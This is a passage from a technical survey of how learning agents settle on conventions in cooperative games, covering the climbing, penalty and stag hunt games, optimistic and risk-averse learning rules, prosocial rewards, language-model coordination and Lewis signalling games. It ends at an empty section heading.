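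The agents don't end up playing the third action, but its presence determines which outcome they reach. Without it, the first action would average −9.5 against a random partner and the second −11.5, so agents that start by choosing each action half the time would learn to reach the payoff of 11. A designer therefore can't predict the result by comparing only the equilibria, and might improve it by removing an action that the agents aren't meant to use.

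### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier's other example adds the problem of choosing between two equally good conventions.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 0 | k |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | k | 0 | 10 |

Both agents earn 10 if they both choose their first action or both choose their third, but if one chooses the first and the other the third, they get a penalty k, which is zero or negative. The second action earns at most 2 but never leads to the penalty. Against a partner choosing at random, the first and third actions average (10 + k)/3 and the second averages 2/3, so the second has the higher average whenever k is below −8. At k = −100, the first and third actions average −30, and the agents almost always learn to choose the second action and earn 2.

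Claus and Boutilier repeated training 100 times at each value of the penalty k and found that agents were more likely to reach one of the good equilibria as k approached zero. The outcome doesn't change abruptly at −8, because early exploration is random. An agent's partner may happen to match its first or third action several times, so the agent forms a high estimate of that action's value and begins to choose it more often.

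Exploration affects this process. If agents always choose at random, their estimates approach the averages and they never adapt to each other. Claus and Boutilier therefore used Boltzmann exploration, which favours actions with higher estimates, more strongly as a "temperature" setting falls. In a simpler game with two matching choices, each worth 10, these learners coordinated quickly and reached each convention in about half of the trials. In the penalty game with k = −10, they sometimes reached a convention worth 10 and sometimes one worth 2. Under two of the optimistic exploration rules that Claus and Boutilier tried, learners reached a convention worth 10 every time.

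They also argued that, if agents keep trying every action but explore less and less, learning converges to an equilibrium with probability approaching 1. That equilibrium may be a bad one, and leaving it usually takes several exploratory moves close together, which become rarer as exploration declines. Agents that recorded the payoff of every joint action performed about the same. Their records showed that a better combination existed, but they still chose their actions based on what their partner had been doing.

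### Checking a game for trouble

Fulda and Ventura (2007) turn these examples into a test in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*. They call it "action shadowing" when an agent's apparently best action rules out a joint action that would pay more, a problem closely related to relative overgeneralisation. They prove that cooperative Q-learners behave optimally if each learns a best reply to the others, the joint action with the highest payoff is not shadowed in this way, and no other joint action gives that payoff.

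The climbing game has a single best joint action, but it is shadowed. The driving game has no shadowing but has two best joint actions, and the penalty game can have both problems. Having a single best joint action and no shadowing is sufficient but not necessary for learners to coordinate well, because independent learners often settle on compatible choices as each keeps adapting to the other.

Having several equilibria can also stop agents from converging at all. In Nash-Q, a method from Hu and Wellman's *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003), each agent estimates a value for every combination of actions. To update an estimate, it treats the values in the next situation as the payoffs of a one-round game, computes a Nash equilibrium of that game, and uses its own equilibrium payoff as the value of the situation. If two agents compute different equilibria, each plans for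 an equilibrium that the other will not play.

Hu and Wellman tested the method on two small grid games. In the first, all equilibria led to the same table of values, called an equilibrium Q-function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that Nash-Q converged in 100% of trials on this game, compared with 20% for independent Q-learning. The second game had three equilibrium Q-functions, and Nash-Q converged in only 68% to 90% of trials. These figures measure convergence rather than success. The number of equilibrium Q-functions predicted the difference between the games, though two games are too few to establish a general rule. The conditions of Hu and Wellman's convergence proof would not have predicted it, because both games violated them.

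### When the gradient points the wrong way

Relative overgeneralisation also affects agents that know the exact gradient of a shared reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, start with two agents who earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. If they choose a with probabilities p and q, their expected reward is

J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

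The slope is 3q − 1 for the first agent and 3p − 1 for the second. When p and q are below 1/3, both slopes are negative and the agents learn to choose b, although they would earn twice as much if both chose a.

The formula for J also explains why. Near the safe outcome, p and q are small, so the second-order gain from choosing a together, 3pq, is much smaller than the first-order loss from choosing a more often, p + q. If both agents choose a 1% of the time, the loss is 0.02 and the gain is 0.0003. If both always choose a, the loss is 2 and the gain is 3. A central planner who could move both agents at once would avoid the problem by replacing joint choices of b with joint choices of a, without passing through any mismatches.

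In this game the better convention is also risk-dominant, so it has the larger basin of attraction, but learning still often fails to reach it. The same calculation as for the stag hunt gives a boundary at p + q = 2/3, so plain gradient learning from independent, uniformly random starts reaches the worse convention 22% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem also occurs in networks where each agent has its own state and only its neighbours affect it directly. In their example, each of two agents can stay in a safe state and earn 1 per step, or go to a meeting point that pays nothing. If both are at the meeting point, each has a 90% chance of moving on to a state that pays 10. An agent that arrives alone usually has to wait. The pair's average reward per step is about 6.18 if both always try to go and 1.87 if both always try to stay. When both almost always try to stay, however,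 the slope for going is about −4.69 for each agent. They prove that if both agents start with a low enough probability of going, policy-gradient learning drives that probability to zero. They don't calculate how low it must be, so the theorem shows that learning can fail but not how often it does.

Agents that can't see the whole state may even stop learning at a policy that is not an equilibrium. In another of their examples, one agent pushes another left or right along three positions without seeing where it is, and both earn 1 whenever the second agent is at either end. If the first agent pushes left half the time, the average reward is 2/3 and the gradient is zero, yet pushing left a quarter of the time would raise the reward to 10/13, or about 0.77. A zero gradient therefore doesn't prove that an agent has found its best reply, although here a small random disturbance would restart learning,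 because the half-and-half policy is the worst available.

Their remedy is entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness in each agent's choices. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, the agents would maximise

J + ι[h(p) + h(q)], where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

and ι sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is highest when an agent chooses both actions equally often, so it pulls the agents away from the safe corner. If it is strong enough, the combined objective has only one peak, and climbing the gradient leads there from any start. In this game ι = 0.75 is enough. At the peak, each agent chooses a about 91% of the time and their average reward is 1.66.

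Too strong a bonus can lower the agents' reward. With ι = 3, there is still only one peak, but the agents choose action a only about 56% of the time and receive about 0.81, less than they would under the safe convention. Zhang and colleagues prove that their networked algorithm approaches the best value of the combined objective, up to estimation and approximation errors, if the bonus is strong and every action keeps some minimum probability during training. They describe entropy regularisation as a remedy but not a universal fix, since the policy that maximises reward plus bonus may be quite different from the one that maximises reward alone.

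## Choosing a learning rule that finds the better convention

If ordinary learners seem likely to miss the better convention given the payoffs, the designer can change how each agent learns. The main choice is how an agent should treat the bad results it gets while its partner is still exploring. The agent can ignore them, give them less weight, or take them as a warning about the partner.

### Optimistic rules

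Ordinary Q-learners miss the payoff of 11 in the climbing game because their early attempts at it usually fail. Optimistic rules give less weight to those failures.

In distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced in 2000, an agent in a one-round game estimates each action's value as the highest reward that action has ever brought and ignores all lower rewards. Once the agents have tried every combination in the climbing game, the row agent's estimates are 11, 7 and 5 and the column agent's are 11, 7 and 6, so both choose their first action. The penalty game needs an extra rule, because each agent has two actions with a highest reward of 10 and the agents could pick different ones. If each agent changes its chosen action only when its highest estimate rises, both keep playing the pair of actions that first earned them 10.

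Hysteretic Q-learning, which Laëtitia Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, takes a smaller step for bad news than for good news:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)) if r ≥ Q(a),

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β(r − Q(a)) if r < Q(a),

where β is smaller than α. With β = α this is ordinary Q-learning, and with β = 0 an estimate never falls. Suppose that the row agent starts with an estimate of 0 for its first action, and that its partner happens to choose columns 1, 2 and 3 in turn. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the estimate changes as follows.

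| Partner's column | Reward | Ordinary estimate | Hysteretic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | −30 | −12.25 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 0 | −6.13 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 11 | 2.44 | 7.27 |
| 2 | −30 | −13.78 | 5.41 |
| 3 | 0 | −6.89 | 5.14 |

Against the same partner choices, the ordinary rule would give estimates of 1.13 for the second action and 2.81 for the third, so the ordinary learner prefers its third action. The hysteretic rule would give 5.41 and 3.63. The hysteretic learner ranks its first action well above its third, but it still ranks its second slightly above its first, because steps this large give a lot of weight to the latest rewards.

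The outcome also depends on the ratio of β to α. If the partner keeps choosing at random and the steps are small, the estimate Q for the first action settles where upward and downward updates balance, at α(11 − Q) = β(Q + 30) + βQ. With a ratio of 0.1, the row agent's estimate is 6.67 for its first action, compared with 4.76 and 4.17 for its other two. The column agent needs a smaller ratio to prefer its first action, because its third action gives a reward of 6 or 5 against two of the three rows and never less than 0. It prefers the first only if β is less than a seventh of α.

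Lenient learning, which Liviu Panait, Keith Sullivan and Sean Luke proposed in 2006, makes the optimism temporary. In a simple version, an agent tries an action several times and learns only from the best result. The number of tries falls as training goes on. Against a random partner, the best of three rewards averages 6.63 for either agent's first action. The next best action averages 5.37 for the row agent and 5.52 for the column agent, so both prefer the first. With the best of only two rewards, the column agent prefers its third action, which averages 5.00, to its first, which averages 2.78. An agent that stops being lenient before its partner's behavior has stabilized can therefore return to the worse convention.

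These rules come from small games. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that the original form of lenient learning requires full knowledge of the payoffs, and that a related method, frequency maximum Q-learning, needs a lot of exploration when there are many possible policies.

### Why random rewards are a problem

Optimism works in the climbing game because a low reward always means that the agents' actions didn't match. If rewards are random, a high reward may just be luck. Suppose that the combination of second actions gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always giving 7. A distributed Q-learner stores the 14 as the value of its second action, so it ranks that action above its first. Both agents then keep choosing their second action and get 7 on average, when they could have got 11.

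A hysteretic learner can avoid this mistake, but only with the right step sizes. Against a random partner, the row agent avoids the gamble if β is more than about 7.3% of α, but the column agent still needs β to be below 14.3% of α. A designer can't calculate this range without knowing the payoffs. A lenient learner eventually averages its rewards, so it can correct the mistake if it is still exploring by then.

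In longer tasks, errors in the agents' own estimates can have a similar effect. Methods that train a group centrally often update towards the highest estimated value among all joint actions in the next situation, and the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, prove that if the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average overestimate is at most

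σ√(2N ln A)

for N agents with A actions each. With five actions, this limit is about 2.5σ for two agents and 5.7σ for ten. This kind of optimism is no help in finding a better convention, since it favours whichever joint action has the luckiest error.

Li and colleagues replace the highest estimate with a weighted average over joint actions that differ from the one that appears best in at most one agent's action. Actions with similar effects get more weight. In one very hard StarCraft benchmark scenario, this raised the median win rate of QMIX, a standard method, from 38% to 76% over five runs.

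### Optimism as risk-seeking

An agent is risk-seeking if it values a gamble above its average payoff. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to put optimism on a mathematical footing. In a game of one round, their method ranks an agent's actions by

V(a) = (1/λ) ln E[exp(λ r(a, b))],

where b is the partner's action, E is the average over the partner's current policy, and λ is the strength of the optimism. When λ is close to zero, V is the ordinary average. When λ is large, V approaches the highest possible reward, as in distributed Q-learning.

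V(a) can also be written, more intuitively, as the average reward the agent would get from an imaginary partner who is as helpful as possible, minus a penalty for how far that partner's policy is from the real partner's. The penalty is 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

In the climbing game with a random partner, λ = 0.2 is enough for both agents to prefer their first action. They value it at 6.03, while the next best action is worth 4.50 to the row agent and 4.26 to the column agent. At λ = 0.1, the column agent still prefers its third action. Random rewards remain a problem because a risk-seeking agent favors variable rewards, whatever causes the variation. If the combination of second actions gives a reward of either 14 or 0, the row agent values its second action at 6.95, more than its first. The version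 of the method that learns from samples also assumes that actions have predictable effects.

Once the agents act deterministically, any difference between the imaginary partner and the real one carries an infinite penalty, so the optimism disappears. Zhang and colleagues prove that the deterministic policies where their exact gradient method can stop are the same as the deterministic Nash equilibria. Optimism therefore affects which equilibrium the agents reach without adding false ones, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they reach the best one.

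They tested the method in two tasks where the agents share all rewards. In a small grid world, two agents earned the most by meeting at one position, but lost 10 if they narrowly missed each other there. Ordinary learners mostly settled at a safer position with a lower reward, while optimistic learners mostly settled at the best one. In the other task, two agents tilted a table to keep a ball in the centre. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting averaged 169.2, hysteretic learning 167.9 and ordinary Q-learning 167.1. These averages are too close to show a convincing difference over ten runs. The difference in consistency is clearer, with a standard deviation of 1.6 for the best optimistic setting and 4.1 for ordinary Q-learning.

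### The case for risk aversion

Two papers from 2026 recommend the opposite attitude. In both, each agent imagines a partner who is as unhelpful as possible, again with a penalty for differing from the real one. An action is then worth

−(1/τ) ln E[exp(−τ r(a, b))],

which is the optimistic formula with λ replaced by −τ. Agents also receive a bonus for randomness. When no agent can improve on this adjusted objective by changing its own policy, they are at a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

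Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, prove that a two-player game has exactly one equilibrium, whatever its payoffs, when the agents have suitable degrees of risk aversion and randomness. This is useful because a designer can often choose how the agents learn but not the game they play. Zhang and Mazumdar's algorithm updates the policies faster than the value estimates, and they prove that it reaches the equilibrium from any start, so separate runs should agree. However, the proof does not guarantee that this equilibrium is the one with the highest reward.

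*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses risk aversion to discourage free-riding, in which one agent leaves the work to the other. In its simplest example, both agents get 1 if at least one of them works, and an agent that works loses 0.4. An ordinary agent does better to idle if its partner works more than 60% of the time. For a risk-averse agent with τ = 5 that must either always work or always idle, the threshold is about 96%. Because of the example's randomness bonus, a partner works only about 95% of the time even when it is sure the other agent will idle. This is below the threshold, so the risk-averse agent does better to work.

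Qu and colleagues prove a general version for symmetric two-player games with a shared reward and private costs. If τ is greater than C/δ², where C depends on the game and the randomness bonus, the agents' costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium. Ending free-riding can still lower the pair's total payoff. In the example, the pair earns 1.6 if one agent works and 1.2 if both do.

Risk aversion can also raise rewards. In another of their examples, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalized for its own effort. Ordinary agents each supply a third of the force needed to reach the target, but both would get higher rewards if each supplied 40%. Risk-averse agents push harder to guard against the other pushing too little. A little risk aversion therefore brings them closer to 40%, but too much makes them overshoot.

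To train larger agents, the researchers give each one an adversary that takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's reward without straying far from the partner's real policy. They compared this with independent PPO, a common policy-gradient method. In a kitchen game where each movement reduces an agent's reward, independent PPO always ended with one agent doing the work. Two agents that had each learned to wait for the other scored badly when paired. The risk-averse agents trained with adversaries shared the work, got higher rewards, and did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own. In a game where two agents chase a third, risk aversion slightly lowered the reward in training but helped with unfamiliar teammates and opponents.

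They also trained pairs of language models to solve school mathematics problems by debate. A pair succeeded only if both final answers were correct. Risk aversion raised the success rate in all six pairings of different-sized models that had trained separately. The largest gain was from 71% to 85%, and the others were between 2 and 4 percentage points.

### When the two recommendations conflict

The disagreement is clearest in the stag hunt, where optimism makes the better convention easier to reach and risk aversion makes it much harder. If an agent must either always hunt stag or always hunt hare, an ordinary agent prefers stag when its partner hunts stag more than 75% of the time. This threshold falls to (e³ − 1)/(e⁴ − 1), or about 36%, for an optimistic agent with λ = 1, and rises to (1 − e⁻³)/(1 − e⁻⁴), or about 97%, for a risk-averse agent with τ = 1.

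In the free-riding example, by contrast, cooperation is the safe choice. An agent that works gets 0.6 whatever its partner does, while an idle agent's payoff depends on what its partner does. Risk aversion therefore encourages cooperation when one agent's effort can replace the other's, and discourages it when both agents must work.

When both are needed, the choice depends on the partners the agents will have after training. If they will work only with their training partners, and failed attempts in simulation do little harm, the main danger is missing a better outcome, so optimism makes sense. If they will work with outsiders, the danger is relying on someone who doesn't cooperate. An agent that always hunts stag with outsiders who do so 60% of the time averages 2.4, less than the 3 it would get from hunting hare. If the outsiders hunt stag 90% of the time, it averages 3.6, but an agent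 with τ = 1 would still choose hare. A designer who can measure how often outsiders cooperate can avoid both mistakes.

### Rewarding agents for a partner's payoff

Instead of changing how agents treat risk, a designer can change what they want. Peysakhovich and Lerer train prosocial agents, which receive (1 − s) times their own reward plus s times their partner's. In their general stag hunt, with payoffs a > b ≥ d > c as defined earlier, the risky action becomes the better choice when the partner takes it with probability above

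p* = [(d − c) − s(b − c)] / (a + d − b − c).

The threshold falls as s rises because b is greater than c. The method therefore helps when a failed attempt to cooperate leaves the agent that tried worse off than the one that didn't. A lone stag hunter gets 0 while the other agent gets 3, so a hunter that values both rewards loses less when the attempt fails. With the usual payoffs, the threshold falls from 75% for a selfish agent to 37.5% for one that values both rewards equally.

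For two plain gradient learners with uniformly random starting policies, the basin of attraction for stag covers 12.5% of the starting points. It grows to about 38% if one agent values both rewards equally, and to about 72% if both do. So a designer who controls only one agent can still improve the odds of reaching stag. In all three of Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid games, making one agent prosocial also raised that agent's own reward, though the effect was weakest in the grid version of the stag hunt.

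The method relies on a partner that adapts, because a prosocial agent may otherwise keep hunting stag alone and get nothing. Larger games may also include situations without the payoff order of a stag hunt, where a very prosocial agent may harm itself for little benefit to its partner. Keeping s at or below 0.5 limits this, because the agent then gives up reward only if their combined reward rises. Prosocial rewards make no difference in the climbing game, where both agents already receive the same payoff.

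### Aiming for the best joint action

In Pareto Actor-Critic, a method from Filippos Christianos, Georgios Papoudakis and Stefano Albrecht, each agent updates its policy as if the others will choose whatever is best for it. This is reasonable in a no-conflict game, in which all agents rank the same outcome highest. The stag hunt is a no-conflict game, although the agents' payoffs are not always identical. An agent that assumes its partner will hunt stag expects 4 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so it learns to hunt stag from any starting point. Christianos and colleagues found that the method reached the best equilibrium in a range of small matrix games.

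Unlike distributed Q-learning, the method estimates the average value of each joint action before it looks for the best one. A gamble between 14 and 0 therefore counts as 7, so the agents prefer the certain 11. Estimating these averages requires access to every agent's actions during training. The assumption fails when interests conflict. If two agents want to meet but prefer different places, each goes to its own favourite and expects the other to come there, so they never meet. Agents can also fail to coordinate when joint actions tie for best. In the penalty game, one agent may aim for the first pair of actions and the other for the third.

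Wang and Sandholm's rule, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, also handles ties. A team Markov game is a task of one or more steps in which all agents have the same expected reward. The agents first replace the payoffs in each situation with a virtual game that pays 1 for every optimal joint action and 0 for everything else. In the climbing game, only the combination worth 11 pays 1, so the −30 penalty no longer deters the agents.

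Each agent then randomly samples recent joint actions and chooses a best reply to them in the virtual game. If the others' actions in the sample are all the same and fit an optimal joint action that the group has recently played, the agent repeats its own part in that joint action. Without this rule, agents with several equally good replies could keep choosing at random and never settle.

When the agents don't know the game, they estimate it as they play. They treat a joint action as optimal if its estimated value is within a small margin of the best. This margin shrinks more slowly than their estimation errors do. Wang and Sandholm prove that the group reaches an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any team Markov game, even with random rewards.

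The guarantee holds only if every agent observes the full situation and everyone's actions, and the agents keep trying every joint action in every situation. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions per situation, so the rule is practical only for small groups. The guarantee applies in the limit of endless learning and gives no success rate for a run of fixed length.

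### Selecting a convention among language-model agents

Groups of language models can also have several workable conventions, such as dividing a problem into parts, or each solving all of it and debating the answers. If some agents follow one convention and some the other, the result may be worse than if all of them followed either one. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this ambiguity with entropy regularisation. Each agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is an action's estimated value and T is a temperature that can differ between agents and situations. The paper proves that only one equilibrium remains if the lowest temperature is greater than a measure of how strongly the agents' incentives depend on each other.

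They illustrate this with a game in which two agents earn 1 each if both choose left, 0.7 if both choose right, and 0 otherwise. The game has three equilibria at low temperatures but only one above a temperature of about 0.26. Just above that temperature, each agent chooses left about 97.5% of the time, and the agents average a reward of 0.95. The simplest of their general proofs guarantees a single equilibrium only above 0.425. A designer who insists on that bound gives up about a fifth of the reward, because the agents then choose left only about 85% of the time and average 0.75.

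In this example, left has the higher payoff and is also the safer choice. In the stag hunt, the choice with the higher payoff is the riskier one, and the same method selects the worse convention. At T = 1, the only equilibrium has each agent hunting stag about 6% of the time. Entropy regularisation can make the outcome predictable, but the designer still has to check which outcome it favours.

Xie and colleagues developed two versions for language models. One only learns to adjust settings such as the randomness of the models' output, and the other also fine-tunes the models. They could directly check the condition for a single equilibrium only in a text version of Hanabi, where it held after about 20 rounds of training. Removing entropy regularisation lowered the Hanabi score from 18.7 to 14.3. Raising all temperatures fourfold satisfied the condition by a wider margin but lowered the score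 to 15.4.

On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the version that leaves the models unchanged scored an average of 4.3 percentage points higher than the best comparable method. Part of this gain came from generating eight sets of answers and selecting among them. When each method generated only one set, it beat three agents with fixed settings by 1.3 points, which better measures what the learned coordination adds. In planning tasks with many constraints, the agents sometimes settled on a consistent but inferior approach, such as respecting common sense while breaking explicit requirements.

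### Matching the rule to the situation

The table pairs each rule with the situation it suits and its main known failure.

| Situation | Rule | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, predictable rewards | Distributed Q-learning | Mistakes a lucky reward for a good action |
| Shared rewards with some randomness | Hysteretic or lenient learning | Fails if the step sizes or the period of leniency are wrong |
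| Failed cooperation mainly hurts the agent who tried | Prosocial rewards | Wastes effort on a partner who doesn't adapt |
| All agents prefer the same outcome | Pareto Actor-Critic | Fails when interests conflict, and can mismatch when outcomes tie |
| Small team that sees everyone's actions | Wang and Sandholm's rule | Needs too much exploration in larger groups |
| Unfamiliar partners, or a temptation to free-ride | Risk-averse learning | Gives up good conventions that need trust |
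| Language models that switch between ways of working | DICE | Can settle on a consistent but worse convention |

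## When the convention is a code or a protocol

Agents that see different things often need a code, so that one can signal what it observes and another can act on the signal. The convention then consists of links between signals and meanings. Many codes could work equally well, but a pair can also settle on a code that loses information.

### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis introduced the standard model of this problem in his 1969 book on convention. In each round, chance picks one of n states of the world. A sender sees the state and sends one of n signals, which mean nothing at first. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of n actions. Each state has one right action, and both agents get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. Because the agents never swap roles, they can't develop opposite codes for the two directions, as the agents with successful misunderstandings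 did.

The best outcome is a signalling system, in which every state has its own signal and the receiver answers each signal with the right action. With three states, six of the 729 combinations of deterministic strategies are signalling systems. All six give the same payoff, so nothing in the game favours one over another.

In the usual model of learning, the agents draw balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each action. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and takes the action on the ball. Both put their balls back, and if the action was right, each adds another ball of the same kind, so an agent becomes more likely to repeat a choice the more often it has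 succeeded.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agents succeed in the first round with signal 1 in state A. The sender's urn for state A now has two balls for signal 1 and one for signal 2. The receiver's urn for signal 1 has two balls for action A and one for action B. The chance of success in the next round rises from 50% to 37/72, or about 51.4%, and further successes strengthen the code.

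Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that with two equally likely states this process reaches a signalling system with probability 1, but it can take a long time. Barrett simulated 1,000 runs of a million rounds each in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006). Three runs still had a success rate below 80% at the end, although they too approached a signalling system when continued.

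### How two states come to share a signal

With three states, learning can stop at a worse code. The table shows one of Barrett's runs after a million rounds, leaving out choices the agents had almost stopped making.

| State | Signal sent | Receiver's action | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (56%) or 3 (44%) | A | 100% |
| B | 2 | B (62%) or C (38%) | 62% |
| C | 2 | B (62%) or C (38%) | 38% |

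This is partial pooling, because states B and C share a signal while state A has two. The average success rate is (1 + 0.62 + 0.38)/3, or 2/3, and it would be the same however the receiver divided its replies to signal 2 between B and C.

Neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. If the sender used signal 3 for state C, the receiver would respond with action A and they would always fail in that state. If the receiver answered signal 3 with action C, they would fail whenever the sender used it for state A. After signal 2, states B and C are equally likely, so actions B and C are equally good replies. To raise their success rate from 2/3 to 1, the sender has to reserve signal 3 for state C and the receiver has to answer it with action C.

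In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018) worked out which codes this kind of learning can reach when all states are equally likely. They represent a code by lines, each joining a state to a signal that the agents keep using successfully forever. The lines divide the states and signals into clusters, and their theorem is that each cluster contains only one state or only one signal. A state can therefore have several signals, and a signal can stand for several states, but not both in the same cluster. They also prove that learning has a positive probability of reaching any such code in which every state and every signal has at least one line.

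The average success rate is the number of clusters divided by the number of states, because the chances of success in each cluster add up to 1. Communication always succeeds in a state with signals of its own. If several states share one signal, their chances add up to 1 because the receiver can choose only one action at a time. With two states and two signals, a single cluster would contain two of each, which the theorem rules out, so there must be two clusters and the code is perfect. With three states there can be two or three clusters, which gives a success rate of 2/3 or 1.

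Barrett's simulations show how often learning fails. A run of the three-state or four-state game counted as a failure if its success rate was below 80% after a million rounds. The figure for eight states is the share of runs with a success rate below 87.5%.

| States | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

Longer training barely helps. In the four-state game, 19 of 100 runs were still failing after 100 million rounds. Most failures in the eight-state game were mild, with success rates between 75% and 87.5%.

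Barrett never saw a run approach a success rate below one half, and conjectured that none would in games with at least as many signals as states. The theorem contradicts the conjecture. With five states and five signals, one state could have four signals while the other four states share the fifth. This code has two clusters and succeeds 40% of the time. Learning reaches it with positive probability, though that probability may be far too small for it to appear in 1,000 runs.

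### Rare states

Partial pooling is more common when some states are rarer than others. Barrett ran the three-state game 100 times for each of five sets of probabilities.

| Probabilities of the states | Perfect code | Partial code | No useful code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% | 80% | 8% |
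| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% | 63% | 37% |

In the last column, the pairs succeeded no more often than a receiver that ignores the signals and always chooses the action for the most common state. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, such a receiver is right 80% of the time. Agents with an 80% success rate may therefore have learned none of the code, though a designer might think they had learned most of it. The success rate should be compared with what the receiver could achieve without signals.

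Agents gain little extra reward from having a separate signal for a rare state, so training does little to teach them one. If the rare states matter most, as dangerous ones do, the designer could show them more often in training or give a larger reward for communicating them correctly.

### Making a perfect code more likely

Agents fail less often when they have more signals than states. In Barrett's three-state game, the failure rate in a set of 200 runs was 12% with three signals and 1.5% with four, and no run failed with five. With four states, the rate fell from 18.5% with no spare signals to 3% with one and 1.5% with two. The drawback is that some states end up with more than one signal.

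Agents can also learn from failure by removing the balls they drew, as long as one ball of each kind remains. In the four-state game, adding one ball after a success and removing one after a failure raised the share of successful runs from 78.1% to 99.2%. Removing two balls lowered it to 76.0%. The best setting depends on the game. With eight states, adding two balls and removing one raised the share of runs with a success rate above 87.5% from 40.6% to 88.8%, but adding one and removing one lowered it to 18.5%.

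In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, Shearer avoids this tuning by rearranging the urns. The sender has an urn for each signal, with balls for the states. It goes through the urns in a fixed order, draws a ball from each, and sends the first signal whose ball matches the current state. If none matches, it stays silent. The receiver has an urn for each action, with balls for the signals, and chooses in the same way. Once the urn for signal 1 contains almost only balls for state A, the sender rarely draws a match from it in state B, so it moves on to another signal.

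Shearer proves that this rule reaches a signalling system with probability 1 for any number of states, whatever their probabilities. In simulations with five states of unequal probability, 99.1% of 10,000 runs had a success rate above 99.9% after 10 million rounds. But agents in separate runs often learned different codes. Senders used signal 1 for the most common state in 47.5% of runs, so a receiver from one run could easily misread a sender from another.

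### When the sender and receiver have different interests

Economists use signalling games to model cases where the sender may want to mislead. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, a worker knows their own ability and decides whether to acquire a costly signal, which costs less for able workers. An employer sees the signal but not the ability, and sets a wage. A game can have both separating equilibria, in which able and less able workers send different signals, and pooling equilibria, in which they all send the same one.

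Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, tested four learning methods on games with two types of sender, two signals and two actions. The methods were projected gradient ascent, mirror ascent, "optimistic" mirror ascent, which adds a look-ahead step, and PPO. They ran each method 50 times on each game. The table gives the share of runs that reached an equilibrium from random starting policies.

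| Equilibria of the game | Gradient ascent | Mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One pooling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pooling and separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several pooling | 82% | 82% | 84% | 98% |
| One semi-separating | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

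In the semi-separating game, one type of sender has to choose at random between two signals in exactly the right proportion. Under most methods, the strategies kept changing and never settled on that proportion. With four types, four signals and four actions, optimistic mirror ascent was again the only method that reached this kind of equilibrium, and it did so in 82% of runs from random starts.

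If a game has several deterministic equilibria, a run that reaches any of them counts as converged. In the job-market game, a run counts whether it ends in separating or pooling, and Sahitaj and colleagues found that the starting point determined which one the agents reached. A designer who wants informative signals therefore can't treat the 100% convergence rate as a success rate.

Their main theorem explains part of the pattern. An equilibrium is strict if each type of sender has a single best signal and the receiver has a single best reply to every signal. Among equilibria in which senders use every signal, the strict ones are exactly those where learning from any nearby point moves at least partly towards the equilibrium. Two families of methods, mirror descent and dual averaging, then converge to such an equilibrium if they start close enough to it.

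The set of starting policies from which the theorem guarantees convergence can be very small. In the simplest example, a sender gets a reward of 1.5 for an honest signal and another 1 if the receiver identifies its type. For this game, the theorem's formula covers only starting policies whose four error probabilities add up to less than 1/16. However, learners in similar games converged from every random start tested.

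Perfect codes in Lewis's game are strict equilibria, as Shearer notes, and partial pooling is not. Partial pooling can still trap learners because it is a range of equilibria. In Barrett's example, the sender can use signals 1 and 3 for state A in any proportion without affecting the reward. Learning can settle at any of these proportions, though it does not tend to return to a particular one.

The honest-signalling example also suggests that a designer who can reward the designated signals enough could select the intended code. In the example, an honest sender gets at least 1.5 and a dishonest one at most 1, so honesty is best whatever the receiver does. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that any game with this property has only one equilibrium, provided that the receiver has a single best reply to each honest signal. Under certain learning rules that limit regret, the agents' average play over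 training approaches that equilibrium from any starting point.

### Training a prover and a verifier

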